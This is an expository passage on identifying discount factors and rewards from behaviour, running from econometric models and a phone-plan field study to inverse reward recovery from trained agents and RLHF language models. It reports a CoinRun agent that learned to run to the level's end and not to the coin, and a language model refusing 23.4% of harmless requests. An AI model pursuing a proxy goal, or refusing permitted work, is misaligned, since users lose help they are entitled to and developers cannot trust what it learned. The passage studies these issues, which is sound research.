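Economists often don't know the discount factor γ either. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) cites proofs by Rust (1994) and by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) that an observer cannot infer it from choices alone. For any γ the observer assumes, some reward fits the choices exactly. For example, if we set the skipper's reward for staying to zero, her behavior in calm weather fits γ = 0.9 with rewards of 8 for sailing out and −11 for sailing home. It fits γ = 0 equally well with rewards of 0.35 and −3.35. Most studies assume a value for γ, such as 0.95.

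The alternative is to find something that changes a person's future prospects but not today's payoff. For example, a student buying a textbook pays the same price today no matter how much she expects to resell it for, so her response to the expected resale price shows how much weight she gives to the future. Economists call the assumption that such a factor doesn't affect today's payoff an exclusion restriction.

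To see how it works, take the equation for the log-odds of action a over action b:

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ [Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − Σ T(s′|s,b) v(s′)]

Suppose the observer knows the reward for action b in every state, and knows that action a has the same unknown reward in two states. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes r(s,a). For any assumed γ, the observer can compute v from how often the agent chooses b, so γ is the only unknown left.

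For the skipper in calm weather, suppose the observer knows that a day in the harbor is worth 0 and a day's fishing is worth 1. The observer also knows that the two trips cost the same, but not the cost c or the discount factor. As before, x is the value of the reef minus the value of the harbor. Her log-odds are 0.35 for sailing from the harbor and 3.35 for staying at the reef:

- 0.35 = γx − c
- 3.35 = 1 + c + γx

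Adding these gives γx = 1.35, so c = 1. How often she stays in each place gives (1 − γ)x = 0.15. Therefore x = 1.50 and γ = 1.35/1.50 = 0.9, which is the correct value.

The result depends on the assumption that both trips cost the same. If the trip home is really free, the observer infers a cost of 0.50 for each trip and a γ of 0.85, which is wrong but fits her behavior perfectly.

Even a correct exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible γ. Suppose a change raises the value of an option by 1 tomorrow and lowers it by 1 the day after. Its effect on today's choice is γ − γ², which is 0.21 for both γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7, so an impatient person and a fairly patient one respond identically. Abbring and Daljord prove that one exclusion restriction narrows γ to a finite list if the observer rules out values very close to 1.

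Magnac and Thesmar proved that a single restriction can determine γ uniquely, but their restriction is on the difference in value between taking action a now and b next and taking b both times, with the best choices afterward in each case. This makes the equation linear in γ, so it has one solution. However, the difference includes future rewards, and Abbring and Daljord argue that researchers can rarely justify assuming that it stays fixed while prospects change. They add that applied studies often cite the theorem incorrectly, as if it covered restrictions on today's payoff.

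Several exclusion restrictions are better than one, because the true γ must be on every list. If the lists have no value in common, at least one assumption is false. A person with present bias, like the skipper who multiplies all rewards after today by 0.7, has two unknown discounting parameters. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that the observer needs at least two restrictions for such a person. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead uses assumptions from economic theory about the shape of the payoff function.

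### A field study of phone customers

The tug's environment was useful because the skipper's choices there depended only on today's reward. Yao, Mela and colleagues found a similar situation among customers of a Chinese mobile phone company (*Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies*, 2012). At first they paid by the minute, so a call early in the month had no effect on the price of later calls. In November 2004 the company offered a random selection of these customers a new plan. The most popular version gave them 450 minutes for 98 yuan a month and charged 0.4 yuan for each extra minute, so a long call early in the month could now make later calls more expensive.

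The analysis covers 284 customers who chose this version. The pay-per-minute months show how much they valued calls when the future didn't matter. The last six days of a month on the new plan show this too, because unused minutes expired. Their use of minutes earlier in the month then shows how much they cared about running out.

| Data used | Weekly discount factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All data, 284 customers | 0.90 | 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.97 |
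| Only periods when the future mattered | 0.95 | Standard error 0.52 |
| All data, each customer separately | Median 0.87 | Standard deviation 0.26 |
| 83 customers on an 800-minute plan | 0.88 | Statistically similar to 0.90 |

The second row shows why the variation was necessary. Without the periods in which the future didn't matter, Yao, Mela and colleagues couldn't rule out a discount factor of either 0 or 1. In a test on simulated customers, they recovered the known discount factor of 0.9 only when they included those periods.

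Researchers typically assume a weekly discount factor of about 0.995. Using that value here instead of the estimate would have understated customers' sensitivity to price by 16%. It would also have led the company to offer a plan with 325 minutes and charge 0.38 yuan for each extra minute, whereas the best plan under the estimated model has 400 minutes and charges 0.36 yuan. The estimated model predicts that the first plan would raise revenue by 0.27% and the second by 1.11%.

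A weekly factor of 0.90 corresponds to an annual interest rate of more than 22,000%. The paper cites other studies that found extreme impatience, but the estimate may reflect more than impatience. A customer who only loosely kept track of her remaining minutes would also use too many early on. Customers did slow down as they approached the limit, so they were paying some attention, but they may not have planned as carefully as the model assumes.

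The study also assumes that customers valued calls the same way before and after the switch. The company chose at random whom to offer the plan, but customers decided whether to accept it, so the estimate may not apply to those who declined.

### Trained agents and the moved coin

Developers know what reward they used to train an AI system, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that led to the same behavior in training. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

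An observer who had seen only the training levels could not have predicted this, because a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end imply the same behavior whenever the coin is at the end. Moving the coin separated these two explanations, but it did not prove that the agent had a reward for reaching the end. A habit of moving right would look much the same.

The training reward is therefore an imperfect standard for checking an inferred reward. If an observer had inferred from the CoinRun agent's behavior a reward for reaching the end, that inference would have been judged wrong against the training reward, even though it predicts the agent's behavior better than the training reward does.

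### Rewards inferred from language models

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In two studies, researchers try to recover the reward from the trained language model's behavior.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scores non-toxic text from the trained model higher than toxic text from the original one. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, trained a larger model, Llama-2-7B, using five different reward models. They trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contained four from the original model.

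| | Joselowitz and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they recovered | A score for toxicity | A score for each response to a prompt |
| Comparison with a known answer | Classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the training reward |
| Model retrained on the inferred reward | About as toxic as the original RLHF model | Preferred to the original RLHF model in 46 to 49% of comparisons |
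| Changed the dynamics or horizon | No | No |

The first study's accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. Joselowitz and colleagues used toxicity to choose the examples, so the method was already told which property mattered. The inferred rewards also classified toxic text slightly better than the training reward did, so they were not the same reward. Eight versions from a single run all classified well but differed in how strongly they rewarded harmless text or penalized toxic text. This variety doesn't help an observer who wants to know which reward the model was trained on, though Joselowitz and colleagues regard it as a strength because it gives developers a choice of rewards.

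Beigi and colleagues compared their inferred reward with the training reward directly. Their introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest correlation, but in their results it is the highest. Their method relies on a formula for a model that maximizes a reward R while staying close to the original model:

R(x,y) = β log(π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π₀ and π₁ are the original and trained models, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The first term only restates how training changed the model's behavior. The second is an unknown number for each prompt, like the one for each state in Theorem 1.

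If each conversation ends after one response, these unknown numbers don't change the prediction, because the response cannot affect which prompt comes next. In a longer conversation, a response affects what the user writes next, so a model might steer users towards some topics and away from others. The unknown numbers could then change the prediction.

Retraining doesn't show whether the inferred reward is the true one either. Beigi and colleagues started from the same original model and used the same training settings, so any reward that fits the first trained model well should produce similar behavior. The retrained model achieved about 94% of the original gain in training reward, but a method that imitates the first trained model without inferring a separate reward did slightly better.

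Beigi and colleagues could still use the inferred reward to reduce needless refusals. They split it into features and used labeled examples of bad behavior to find the features that rewarded such refusals. After they retrained the model with a penalty on these features, it refused 8.2% of harmless requests instead of 23.4%, and refused at least as many harmful ones. They acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same behavior, but say their method doesn't need the exact one.

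### Checking a reward in a held-out environment

When the true reward is unknown, the main way to check an inferred reward is to predict the agent's behavior in an environment not used to infer it, then compare the prediction with what the agent does. New data from the original environment provide a much weaker check. They can show that a reward fits badly, but all the rewards that fit well lead to the same predictions there.

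*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests another benchmark, based on models of how people infer each other's goals. Agreement with such a model would show that a reward is plausible to people, but people could be mistaken about a language model.

A held-out environment can narrow down the reward only if the remaining candidates predict different behavior there. The observer can check this in advance with the rank test for a third environment. If all the candidates predict the same behavior and the agent does something else, at least one assumption about the agent is false. If the prediction is correct, the observer has some support for the assumptions but has not ruled out any candidate. In CoinRun, the levels with a moved coin were informative because the candidates predicted different behavior in them.

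For a language model, researchers could change how a simulated user responds and how many turns are left. In one version, the user might rephrase a request after a refusal, and in another, the user might end the conversation. An observer who had inferred the reward from some of these versions could predict the model's behavior in the others.

Even when a prediction is correct, no held-out environment can rule out that the agent has the opposite reward and acts to minimize it, because its behavior would be the same. A held-out environment also cannot reveal rewards for things the agent cannot influence there.

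Observers usually also need to assume that the agent knows the transition dynamics, because choices alone do not separate what people want from what they believe. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was clear, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, so the researchers could infer the players' beliefs about where to serve.

An agent's mistaken beliefs can go undetected in any number of held-out tests. Suppose a skipper with γ = 0.95 wrongly believes that, wherever she fishes, a tug will tow her boat back to the harbor on one night in 19. She behaves exactly like a skipper with γ = 0.9 who doesn't believe this, in every environment. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will predict her choices correctly until the skipper learns that there is no tug. A phone customer who expects to lose her phone before the end of the month would look impatient for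 the same reason. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs evidence about beliefs, such as the skipper's own estimate of the chance of a tow.
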